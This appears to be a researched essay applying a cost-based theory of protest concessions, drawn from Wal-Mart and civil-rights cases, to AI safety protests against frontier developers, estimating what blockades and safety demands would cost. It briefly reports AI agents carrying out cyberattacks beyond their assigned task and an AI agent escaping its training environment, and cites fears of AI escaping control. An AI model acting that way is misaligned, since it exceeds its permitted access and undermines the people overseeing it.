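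Wal-Mart did not give in everywhere, and the pattern fits a comparison of costs. A new store takes customers from the company's other stores nearby, so giving up a store far from any other Wal-Mart costs more. The researchers estimated a store's profitability from its distance to other Wal-Marts, allowing for its distance from a distribution center. Wal-Mart was more likely to persist against protest when the estimate was higher. It was less likely to persist when an organization led the protest, or when another town in the state had already restricted the size of shops. When it did open a store despite protest, it gave local causes about $1,900 more than usual, a very small concession for a company of that size.

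The effect of protest may be smaller than the estimate suggests. The study records whether a store opened but not why, so it treats a store that officials blocked the same as one that Wal-Mart gave up voluntarily. Proposals that Wal-Mart quietly dropped without any protest were also less likely to reach the newspapers, and so less likely to be in the data.

Luders counts only the losses that a movement causes, but a protest may also reveal existing trouble, such as shoppers who would have stayed away from the new store anyway. Ingram and colleagues found that no form of protest worked better than another, although a lawsuit should cost a company more than a petition does. This suggests that Wal-Mart was reacting mainly to what it learned about the town from the protest. If so, the company was still comparing expected losses, but the protesters had not caused all of them.

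Few firms can run such a test so easily. Wal-Mart could withdraw a proposal and try the next town, but a merchant in 1960 would have had trouble desegregating his lunch counter for a week to see which customers left, because the students would have returned if he segregated it again.

### Whose costs count?

A company may gain from a concession that harms some of its employees. Dow and Perotti (2010), in *Resistance to Change*, argue that this conflict explains why established firms often lose their lead when markets shift. A radical change creates winners and losers among the employees, and the losers resist it. They can do so when loyal customers protect the firm from the consequences. Some of the winners may leave to found new firms, where nobody has an old position to defend.

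The conflict Dow and Perotti describe could also arise over a movement's demand, though they don't write about protest. Suppose a boycott costs a company $2 million a year and the product that campaigners object to earns it $1 million. The owners would be better off dropping the product if that ended the boycott. But the head of the division that makes it would lose their job, and the board may rely on that same person to forecast how long the boycott will last. The board could then refuse the demand because the forecast was biased.

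One reply is to estimate the costs for whoever makes the decision, as with the city commission in Montgomery. That works when one person or group is clearly in charge, but less well when several can delay a decision and none can make it alone. For this reason, Turner and De Fazio treat a target as both a single player and an arena where people struggle. Ingram and colleagues expect this to matter less in business, since Wal-Mart has simpler goals and a more coherent organization than a government. They are probably right about a chain choosing store sites, but a demand that would close a whole division is more likely to split a company.

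### Refusing a cheap demand

A firm that fears later demands may see a cheap concession as an expensive one. If granting one request costs $10,000 and encourages five more like it, the firm is deciding whether to spend $60,000. It would then lose less by sitting through a boycott that costs $40,000.

Luders includes in the concession cost the later demands that giving in might encourage. But nobody can observe demands that never came, so a researcher could use them to explain any refusal. It helps to ask how many other people could make the same demand and whether they would hear about the concession.

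Wal-Mart had good reason to worry about both costs because it had thousands of towns to consider. Protests were more likely where earlier ones nearby had succeeded, although this may be because neighboring towns were alike. Yet the company opened only about a third of the proposed stores that drew protests. Ingram and colleagues suggest that it feared looking like a bully more than it feared looking weak, since a bitter fight with one town could have united opponents elsewhere. Withdrawing also attracted little attention. They found only 13 reports in the national press, about one for every 50 withdrawals. A firm that must concede in public, or to a national organization with further demands, has more reason to refuse.

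### Firms that change their minds

Some targets may concede because protesters convince them. Fishman and Everson argue in *Mechanisms of Social Movement Success* (2016) that scholars have relied too heavily on disruption to explain why movements win. They use "conversation" to describe cases where the protesters' words matter more than any physical disruption.

Their main example comes from Portugal. In September 2012 its government planned to take more payroll tax out of every employee's wages. The president and his advisers met in the presidential palace in Lisbon, where they could hear demonstrators chanting outside. The prime minister said his government was "not deaf or blind", and it withdrew the plan.

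According to Fishman and Everson, conversation requires protesters to explain their grievance in terms that outsiders understand, and people in power to regard them as worth hearing. They argue that Portuguese politicians are willing to listen because of the revolution that brought democracy in the 1970s. Spanish authorities have been less receptive. In Burgos in January 2014, residents of a working-class district opposed an expensive street redesign. The city council tried to discredit them and gave up the plan only after several nights of fires and clashes with the police.

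But the Portuguese case does not clearly separate persuasion from cost. A large, angry crowd also warns politicians that they may lose votes. To show that persuasion was the cause, one would need evidence that ministers had come to think the tax was unfair, not just unpopular.

Both examples concern governments, and the evidence on businesses points mostly the other way. Two Nashville department store owners turned down James Lawson's request in late 1959, but six of the city's stores opened their counters the following May, after sit-ins and a boycott. The moral case had not changed, but refusing had become much more costly. Russell and Lamme found that business was slow to take a public stand. They describe responses ranging from job training programs to resisting integration, so some firms evidently remained unconvinced.

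Persuasion can also change what a firm expects a concession to cost. A merchant who learned that white customers in Winston-Salem had kept coming changed his mind about what conceding would cost him. Luders's argument covers that case, but not a firm that has little to fear from refusing and grants an expensive demand because its managers have come to think it is right. Such a firm would probably also keep its promise after the protests end, even when breaking it would be profitable.

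### How much each objection removes

Fear of further demands is the weakest objection to Luders's argument, because his definition of the concession cost already allows for it. Uncertainty makes predictions less exact, especially when the disruption and concession costs are close, but firms can still act on their best guesses. If some firms concede because they are persuaded, the argument doesn't explain those concessions, but so far there is little evidence of persuasion among businesses under protest.

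Divisions within a firm are a more serious problem for the cost-based explanation, because a large company's total profits and losses may not predict its decision even if everyone involved is calculating carefully. Strong convictions, where they apply, weaken the explanation further, because comparing costs cannot predict when a person who would accept any loss will give in.

Circularity is the most serious objection, and the replies to the other objections can make it worse. A researcher who already knows the outcome can make any decision fit the theory by adding an emotional cost, deciding that somebody else was really in charge, or supposing that the firm feared later demands. Researchers can avoid this by deciding whose costs to count, and how to measure them, before looking at what the firm did. Wal-Mart's distances and the 1959 incomes meet that standard better than most case studies,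 but they measure only part of what a firm could lose.

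## What protest costs AI developers

Nobody yet knows whether AI developers will give in to the people protesting outside their offices, so anyone estimating the costs now cannot adjust them to fit the outcome. The main targets are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Many protesters fear that AI systems will escape human control and could kill everyone, and they want the companies to stop or pause work on more powerful systems. The protests have grown since 2025 but still seem to cost the companies very little.

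### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023. The group takes its name from an open letter by the Future of Life Institute, now its largest single funder (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Holly Elmore runs a separate American organization, PauseAI US. Both groups reject breaking the law.

People worried about AI safety traditionally worked with AI companies, research centers and think tanks, partly because they wanted to be taken seriously. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had been involved in PauseAI, wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which UnHerd (2026) compares to the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

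The disagreement affects how much disruption the movement can cause. A blockade might close an office that a lawful march would leave open, but few people will risk jail to join a blockade. The split also makes it harder for a developer to end the protests by making concessions, because no one person could call them all off. Stop AI said in April 2026 that it had removed both founders the year before, yet Reichstadter was back at a Stop AI protest that November. In Birmingham, by contrast, Martin Luther King could persuade students to go back to class.

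### Protests since 2025

- **September 2025:** Reichstadter begins a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, starts another outside Google DeepMind in London, as The SF Standard (2025) reported. Reichstadter's lasts 30 days, according to Futurism.
- **December 2025:** Police arrest Reichstadter at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away. He and other Stop AI members are already awaiting trial for earlier protests, according to KQED, a local public broadcaster.
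- **March 2026:** A group called Stop the AI Race marches from Anthropic to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Trazzi, one of the organizers, calls it the biggest AI safety protest in American history.
- **July 2026:** Hundreds of people gather at OpenAI and march to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Hunter (2026), in *Photos*.
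- **August 2026:** Wynd Kaufmyn goes to jail for locking OpenAI's doors during a protest, as IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports.
- **20 October 2026:** About two dozen people rally outside OpenAI's office. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports rallies the same day across 50 American cities and college campuses.
- **19 November 2026:** More than 100 people demonstrate outside Anthropic on the day its shares begin trading. Some block the front doors, and by 2:30 p.m. police have at least four in handcuffs, according to Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. The police plan to ticket and release them. In New York, police arrest at least four more people who rush to block the entrance of the Nasdaq building, as Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*, reports.
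- **21 November 2026:** PauseAI draws about 1,000 people to a rally in London. Hundreds join another march there on 5 December, organized by Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull The Plug UK, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.
- **23 November 2026:** Elliot Callender, aged 22, starts posting daily updates on a hunger strike outside Anthropic, according to Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*. On 2 December Callender is on the tenth day, as Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reports.

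Few of these protests interrupted anyone's work. A hunger strike can last for weeks, but it mainly harms the striker. The London rallies pressured the British government, not developers directly.

Companies also have to protect staff from violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. The following April someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. Most of the expense of guards and lockdowns is not a disruption cost by Luders's definition, because OpenAI could not expect a settlement with either group to stop a lone attacker.

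### What one blocked day costs

Anthropic is the easiest developer to study because it published its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $33.2 billion over nine months, or about $122 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Revenue was growing quickly, so the daily figure was probably higher by November.

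The company also has plenty of cash. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. A private sale at the same time brought the total to about $119.5 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). Anthropic had raised another $65 billion in May. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). OpenAI, which has not yet sold shares to the public, was recently aiming for $1.25 trillion.

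When protesters block the entrance to an Anthropic office, the main loss is the time of employees who cannot get to their desks. Customers can keep using Claude, and Anthropic can keep selling it, because the models run in data centers.

The upper estimate assumes that 5,000 people work at the headquarters and that each costs the company $1 million a year in pay, shares and overheads, or $4,000 a day over 250 working days. It also assumes that the blockade keeps everyone out all day, that nobody works from home, and that guards, lawyers and repairs cost another $1 million. The table compares this with a milder case, in which most people use another door or work on a laptop and the company loses 5 percent of the day's work.

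| | Upper estimate | Milder case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a full day's work by 5,000 people | $20 million | $20 million |
| Share of that work lost | 100% | 5% |
| Value of lost work | $20 million | $1 million |
| Guards, lawyers and repairs | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| Total | $21 million | $1.1 million |
| Share of average daily revenue | 17% | 0.9% |

The headcount is a guess, but doubling it would raise the upper estimate to only $41 million, about a third of a day's revenue. Employees' time may also be worth more than their pay, particularly if a delay lets a rival release a better model first. But even if each blocked day cost Anthropic a full day's revenue, the loss would be about 0.1% of the money it raised in November.

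A long blockade would be more serious. At the upper estimate, blocking the office every working day for a year would cost Anthropic $5.25 billion, or about 12 percent of a year's revenue. That begins to approach the loss in Greensboro, where Woolworth's lost 20 percent of its sales in 1960. But the protesters would need to replace everyone the police removed every day, and Anthropic could have its staff work from home.

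### Bad press and the share price

Callender is counting on publicity more than on lost work. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, quotes Callender as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if the protest had to last 40 days or more. King calls this mediated disruption.

It is unusually hard for protesters to embarrass a company by calling its product dangerous when the company has already said so. Pho reports that Anthropic warned in the paperwork for its share sale that without proper safeguards advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors read this and bought the shares anyway. Protesters can still accuse the company of hypocrisy, which may bother its employees more than its investors.

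Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the day of the blockade and closed at $97, 17 percent above the offer price. Prices often swing widely on a first day of trading, so the fall is not evidence that the protest hurt the company. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower total value than the $1.5 trillion at the offer price, presumably because the two figures count different shares.

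Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, bad publicity could cost its shareholders a great deal on paper. A fall of 0.46 percent, the average King found when a boycott was announced, would take about $6 billion off the company's value, nearly 300 times the upper estimate for a blocked day. But there is no sign yet that an AI safety protest has moved the share price.

### Customers who leave for other reasons

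Transformer argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over AI companies. Some are already angry, though often about issues other than human extinction.

In 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes posts about quitting that drew tens of thousands of upvotes on Reddit. People can upvote a post without canceling, so the upvotes are weak evidence of how many did. If a million subscribers paying $20 a month had left permanently, OpenAI would have lost $240 million a year in revenue, about what Anthropic takes in every two days.

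The commenters complained about military uses of AI, President Trump, privacy, the treatment of artists, and the water and electricity that data centers use. OpenAI could address several of these complaints without slowing its research. By Luders's definition, a loss that the company could end by giving up a military contract does not pressure it to pause AI development. A customer who switches from ChatGPT to Claude is still paying a frontier developer.

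### Neighbors of data centers

Opposition to data centers could cost much more. *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) describes people across the United States risking arrest to oppose data centers in their own communities. As with nuclear reactors, delay is expensive. If local opposition holds up a half-built $10 billion data center for a year, the delay costs $800 million at 8 percent interest. That is nearly a week of Anthropic's revenue and 38 times the upper estimate for blocking an office for a day.

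Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure, so $10 billion is only about 1 percent of that. Its contracts would determine whether Anthropic or the firm building the data center paid for the delay.

Local opponents of data centers mostly want to protect their own water, electricity bills and surroundings. A company can satisfy them by building somewhere else, as Wal-Mart did when a town protested against a proposed store. But local opponents could slow AI development even if no developer conceded anything, because a company with fewer data centers has less computing power to train new models. To do so, residents would have to block projects in a great many places at once, since a developer only needs enough towns willing to accept its data centers.

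### Staff and voters

Employees who resign over safety want much the same things as the protesters. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that the November demonstrators included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". One resignation costs a company this size almost nothing. Even if 100 people left and the company lost a year of work worth $1 million from each, the cost would be $100 million, less than one day's revenue. The loss could be much larger if those who left were among the few people who knew how to train the next model, or if they went to a competitor.

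Political spending is a rough measure of how seriously the industry takes voters. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million, according to Transformer. The higher figure is only slightly more than Anthropic's daily revenue. This spending isn't purely a disruption cost, because companies would spend money on elections to win favorable laws even if nobody protested.

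Voters dislike AI, but a poll that Transformer cites found that extinction came last among their concerns about it. Activists disagree about how to respond. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks the movement needs to join people who are worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that such a coalition would abandon the issue of extinction when laws were being written. In Luders's terms, Leicht's worry is that politicians and companies could satisfy most of the coalition with a concession that costs much less than a pause.

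The "Freeze AI Now" campaign tries to avoid this by having everyone make the same demand. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions founded its organizer, Irreplaceable, in August 2026. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners such as National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement alongside Stop the AI Race. If nurses and climate activists held out for a freeze, the losses they caused would add to the pressure for one. So far the coalition has shown that it can hold rallies in many places, but it hasn't shown that it can cost a developer money.

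### Compared with the lunch counters

The sit-ins also spread to dozens of cities, but Woolworth's had a store in each of them that protesters could disrupt. A rally in Florida doesn't interrupt OpenAI's business, and protesters in Anthropic's lobby can't keep customers from using Claude the way students kept customers from sitting at a lunch counter.

Unlike the dime stores, AI developers also don't rely on the protesters as customers. If all 1,000 people at PauseAI's London rally had canceled a $20-a-month Anthropic subscription, the company would have lost $240,000 a year, which it earns in about three minutes. Biggs and Andrews expected disruptive protest to work less well against this kind of target.

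Researchers inside the companies come closest to having the shoppers' leverage, because they are hard to replace and some of them share the protesters' fears. If a large group of them refused to work on more powerful models, it could cost a developer far more than a protest outside its office. But they may not keep this leverage for long. People protested at Anthropic's office in November partly because they feared that the companies are using powerful models to do their research. The more of that research the models do, the less a walkout would cost.

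## What AI safety demands would cost, and whether developers will yield

Protest costs frontier developers so little that their response to a demand should depend mostly on what granting it would cost. A developer could publish a safety report for less than a day's revenue, but halting its research would eliminate most of the value its shareholders paid for.

### Seven demands, from cheap to expensive

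| Demand | What the developer could lose | Prediction while protest costs little |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety reports | Staff time and some secrecy | Conformer |
| Allow outside testing | Staff time, secrecy and perhaps a few weeks | Conformer |
| Protect whistleblowers | Control over bad news | Conformer |
| Delay a release | Sales, and customers who switch to a rival | Conformer if the delay is short, resister if it is long |
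| Pause if rivals also pause | Growth, but not its place in the race | Resister, though close to the line |
| Stop using AI to improve AI | Speed of research, and its place in the race | Resister |
| Halt work on more capable models | Most of its expected growth | Resister |

The first three demands cost so little that their order hardly matters. A developer that employed 50 people just to write safety reports, at $1 million a year each, would spend $50 million a year, which Anthropic takes in about every ten hours. Publishing can also help rivals. In November 2026 OpenAI released its models' scores on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

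Outside testing also exposes a developer's secrets and takes time. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers that a voluntary federal scheme could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to government testing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A company loses little if the tests run while it prepares for launch, but it could lose much more if the testers could block the launch.

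An AI developer can protect whistleblowers without giving up sales. But employees who can speak safely may reveal things that embarrass the company, so this concession could raise its disruption costs later.

If a new model would bring in an extra $20 million a day, delaying it by 30 days would cost $600 million, about five days of Anthropic's revenue. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a rival's newer model and stayed. Developers sometimes accept such losses. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use because of safety concerns.

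A pause that also bound rivals would cost a developer less than pausing alone, because customers could not leave for a better model. The developer would still lose the sales that new models bring and have to pay for the data centers it had ordered. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, points out that the company had just reached a valuation of $965 billion. By November investors were paying far more for its shares, so they either did not expect a pause or did not expect one to hurt Anthropic much. Making the offer cost Anthropic almost nothing, since no rival could yet meet its condition.

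A ban on using AI to improve AI would affect how developers now work. According to Anthropic's own June figures, cited in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, and a typical engineer shipped about eight times as much code each day as in 2024. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, but losing Claude's help would still slow the company a great deal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share-sale filing to mean that recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) is its core business plan and that it will lose to rivals without it. A ban that covered only AI research without human oversight would cost less than one that also covered coding assistants.

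Under a full halt, Anthropic could keep selling its current models. But its offer price valued it at about 34 times its annual revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect enormous growth. If rivals kept developing new models, Anthropic would soon lose existing customers too.

Developers are currently neither accommodators nor vacillators on any demand, because both types face high disruption costs and developers do not. If protests became very expensive for them, developers would probably grant the first few demands quickly and waver over the last few.

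### The prediction in premises

The case for expecting resistance runs as follows.

1. A firm yields only when it expects protest to cost it more than conceding.
2. Protest costs frontier developers little.
3. The strongest demands threaten developers' main business and their place in the race.
4. Therefore, developers will resist those demands.

The conclusion depends on the first premise, that firms yield only when disruption would cost them more than conceding. If firms also yield for other reasons, a developer might grant an expensive demand even though hardly anybody is protesting. Montgomery's bus company finally desegregated because a federal court ordered it to, so the premise can cover only voluntary concessions. It has held up well for those, since cigarette and reactor makers did not give up a profitable main product under protest. The most likely exceptions are the AI executives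 who, unlike cigarette executives, warn that their product might end civilization.

The second premise is true now but might not stay true. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies among those who had called for action by July 2026. They would be hard to replace, but so far they have kept working. A serious accident might also bring many more people into the movement, though the damage from the accident would not count as a disruption cost.

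The third premise is strongest for a full halt. If a halt destroyed only a tenth of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value, shareholders would lose $150 billion. The upper estimate of the cost of blocking its headquarters is $21 million a day, so protesters would have to block it every working day for more than 28 years to do as much damage. The premise is weaker for a joint pause, which would threaten the companies' growth but leave their competitive ranking unchanged.

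### Leaders who share the fears

ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that by September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, agreed that AI development needed to slow down. If they mean it, slowing down would give them something they want, so the usual estimate of the concession cost is too high.

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a group of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks unrelated to the task OpenAI had given them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He does not mention protesters as a reason, so his change of mind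 is weak evidence that protest persuades executives.

A leader who fears catastrophe may still gain little by pausing alone. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if everyone races, 5 percent if everyone pauses, and 9.8 percent if only her company pauses. A joint pause would reduce the danger by five percentage points and preserve her company's position among its rivals, whereas pausing alone would reduce it by 0.2 points and might ruin the company. She could even think that pausing alone would increase the danger, if she trusts her rivals less than herself.

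Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic arguing that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". Felstead adds that each developer may believe it is more careful than the others and so conclude that it should keep going. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all developers to pause for six months, and none did.

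The argument for a joint slowdown is also convenient for a company that is ahead, because a slowdown would tend to keep the leader in front. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's warning but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he made it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

Leaders' convictions do seem to lead companies to make some commercial sacrifices. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from the isolated environment where it was being trained, and the company complained of "a real competitive cost". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, though he is not a neutral source. Anthropic's founders may also have more freedom than most executives to lose money on principle. Mowshowitz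 thinks a special class of share lets them largely run the company indefinitely, so outside shareholders could not easily replace them for doing so.

But neither company has given up its competitive position. OpenAI's pause was temporary. Anthropic committed on its own to "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access much like an employee's, but said that slowing the industry required coordination. One would expect this of people who sincerely hold these fears and think their rivals will keep going.

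### Concessions so far, and who won them

The clearest concession came from Google in 2018. It was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and around a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and a week later it promised not to design AI for weapons.

Luders's argument easily explains this case. Google was an accommodator, and the pressure came from its own employees. It badly needed its AI researchers, who had many other job offers. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million at first, with hopes that it would later grow to $250 million a year. Even the larger figure was about 0.2 percent of the company's revenue that year.

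In February 2025 Google dropped the promise about weapons, which no law or contract had required it to keep. It cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. By then its American rivals had begun seeking military work, which raised the cost of keeping the promise. Staff protest had also become less of a threat. In 2024 Google had fired about 50 workers after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

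The 2025 dispute over Google's safety reports was about a demand that would cost much less to meet. In 2024 Google and other developers had promised governments that they would be open about how they assessed dangerous capabilities. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June, and in August 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

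The protest came after the April report, so it cannot have prompted it, though earlier criticism from researchers and journalists may have. Google behaved much like a conformer in an industry where the custom of publishing safety reports was weakening, since OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate report. Google published a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the same month it released the model. By then California had passed a law that would soon require such reports, so the protesters may deserve only some of the credit.

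OpenAI's reversal on restructuring was more expensive. In December 2024 it proposed ending its nonprofit parent's control of the business. Investors wanted a simpler structure, and a funding round of up to $40 billion could shrink by half if the company did not restructure. Critics, including former employees, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's founding documents put its charitable purpose above any wish to build advanced AI, and cited Altman's 2017 statement that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions "to benefit shareholders". In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

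OpenAI said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The attorneys general were probably decisive, because they had legal power over the charity's assets and could have blocked the deal. The letter's signatories had no such power, but they gave the officials arguments and some public support. Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI over the plan. Investors still got much of what they wanted. In October 2025 OpenAI became a company with ordinary shares and a public mission, and the nonprofit kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the board. OpenAI faced high disruption costs and high concession costs, and it compromised, as one would expect of a vacillator.

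Inexpensive concessions can also help developers recruit researchers. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, competition for researchers can make a safety report or an outside test worthwhile for a developer even without any protest.

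None of the three cases involved a developer giving up work on more capable models.

### Limits that rivals accept together

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

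They suggested perplexity as a common measure. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could game it, and that a limit based on it would push them toward reinforcement learning. Perplexity does not reflect this later stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code.

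In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved over time about 52 percent as fast as the best models did. If the most advanced private models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies would move money and researchers into whatever the limit did not cover.

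President Trump and six AI companies have already signed a looser joint agreement. The September 2026 accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The six companies are rivals, but they could sign together because none was giving up much.

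### When a joint pause looks like a cartel

AI developers who agreed with each other to pause could violate competition law, because American courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to supply less without asking whether they had a good reason. Nashville's stores didn't have to worry about this when they opened their lunch counters on the same day, since they were agreeing to serve more people.

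Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but the companies have little reason to trust each other. A formal agreement with notification, checks and penalties would be more trustworthy, but it would also give a court the evidence that the competitors had conspired. A middle version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend.

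Courts may not accept safety as a defense either. Engineers once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. A court might see catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust liability could deter even joint testing and shared safety research. The legal risk also gives a reluctant developer a respectable reason to refuse, much as the seating laws did for Montgomery's bus company.

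An act of Congress would remove most of the problem, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring.

### Would a law do what the 1964 Act did?

State laws already cover the demands that are cheapest for developers to meet. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 12 minutes, so the fine alone would not deter it. But the laws require Anthropic and its large rivals to keep up practices that were previously voluntary.

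In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws of this kind into national law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Like the drugstore chains of 1963, OpenAI may want its competitors to bear the same costs it does.

The federal bans go much further. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and to pause advanced AI development. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Neither ban is law. KQED reports that the activists who walked out in October also wanted Congress to act, which makes sense if developers are far from yielding on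 their own.

A federal ban would stop one American developer from profiting when another paused, and its executives could tell shareholders they had no choice. But it would not bind a developer in China, and customers can switch to a foreign model more easily than Southern diners could find a segregated restaurant after 1964. In that respect a ban would be more like the ruling that desegregated theatres in Washington but not in Virginia. Congress could bar foreign models from the American market, which would protect American developers' sales at home but not abroad. Amodei's plan therefore includes safety talks with China and continued limits on exports to it.

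A ban would also be harder to check than desegregation was. In 1964 a Black customer could test a restaurant by asking for a table, but nobody can tell from outside a data center whether its machines are being used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks, might be able to tell. They would need access to every major developer, including foreign ones if the limits were to hold worldwide.

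If rivals were the only obstacle, developers should welcome a strict law that bound all of them. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 removed that obstacle for restaurant owners who feared only their segregated rivals. AI developers do welcome some laws, and Amodei proposes five principles for one, including testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", five months after his company raised the possibility of a joint pause. The two positions may be consistent if he would accept a short, verified pause but considers one unlikely. Still, he gives reasons to continue that no agreement among American companies would remove, such as AI's medical benefits and the danger of authoritarian states developing advanced AI first.

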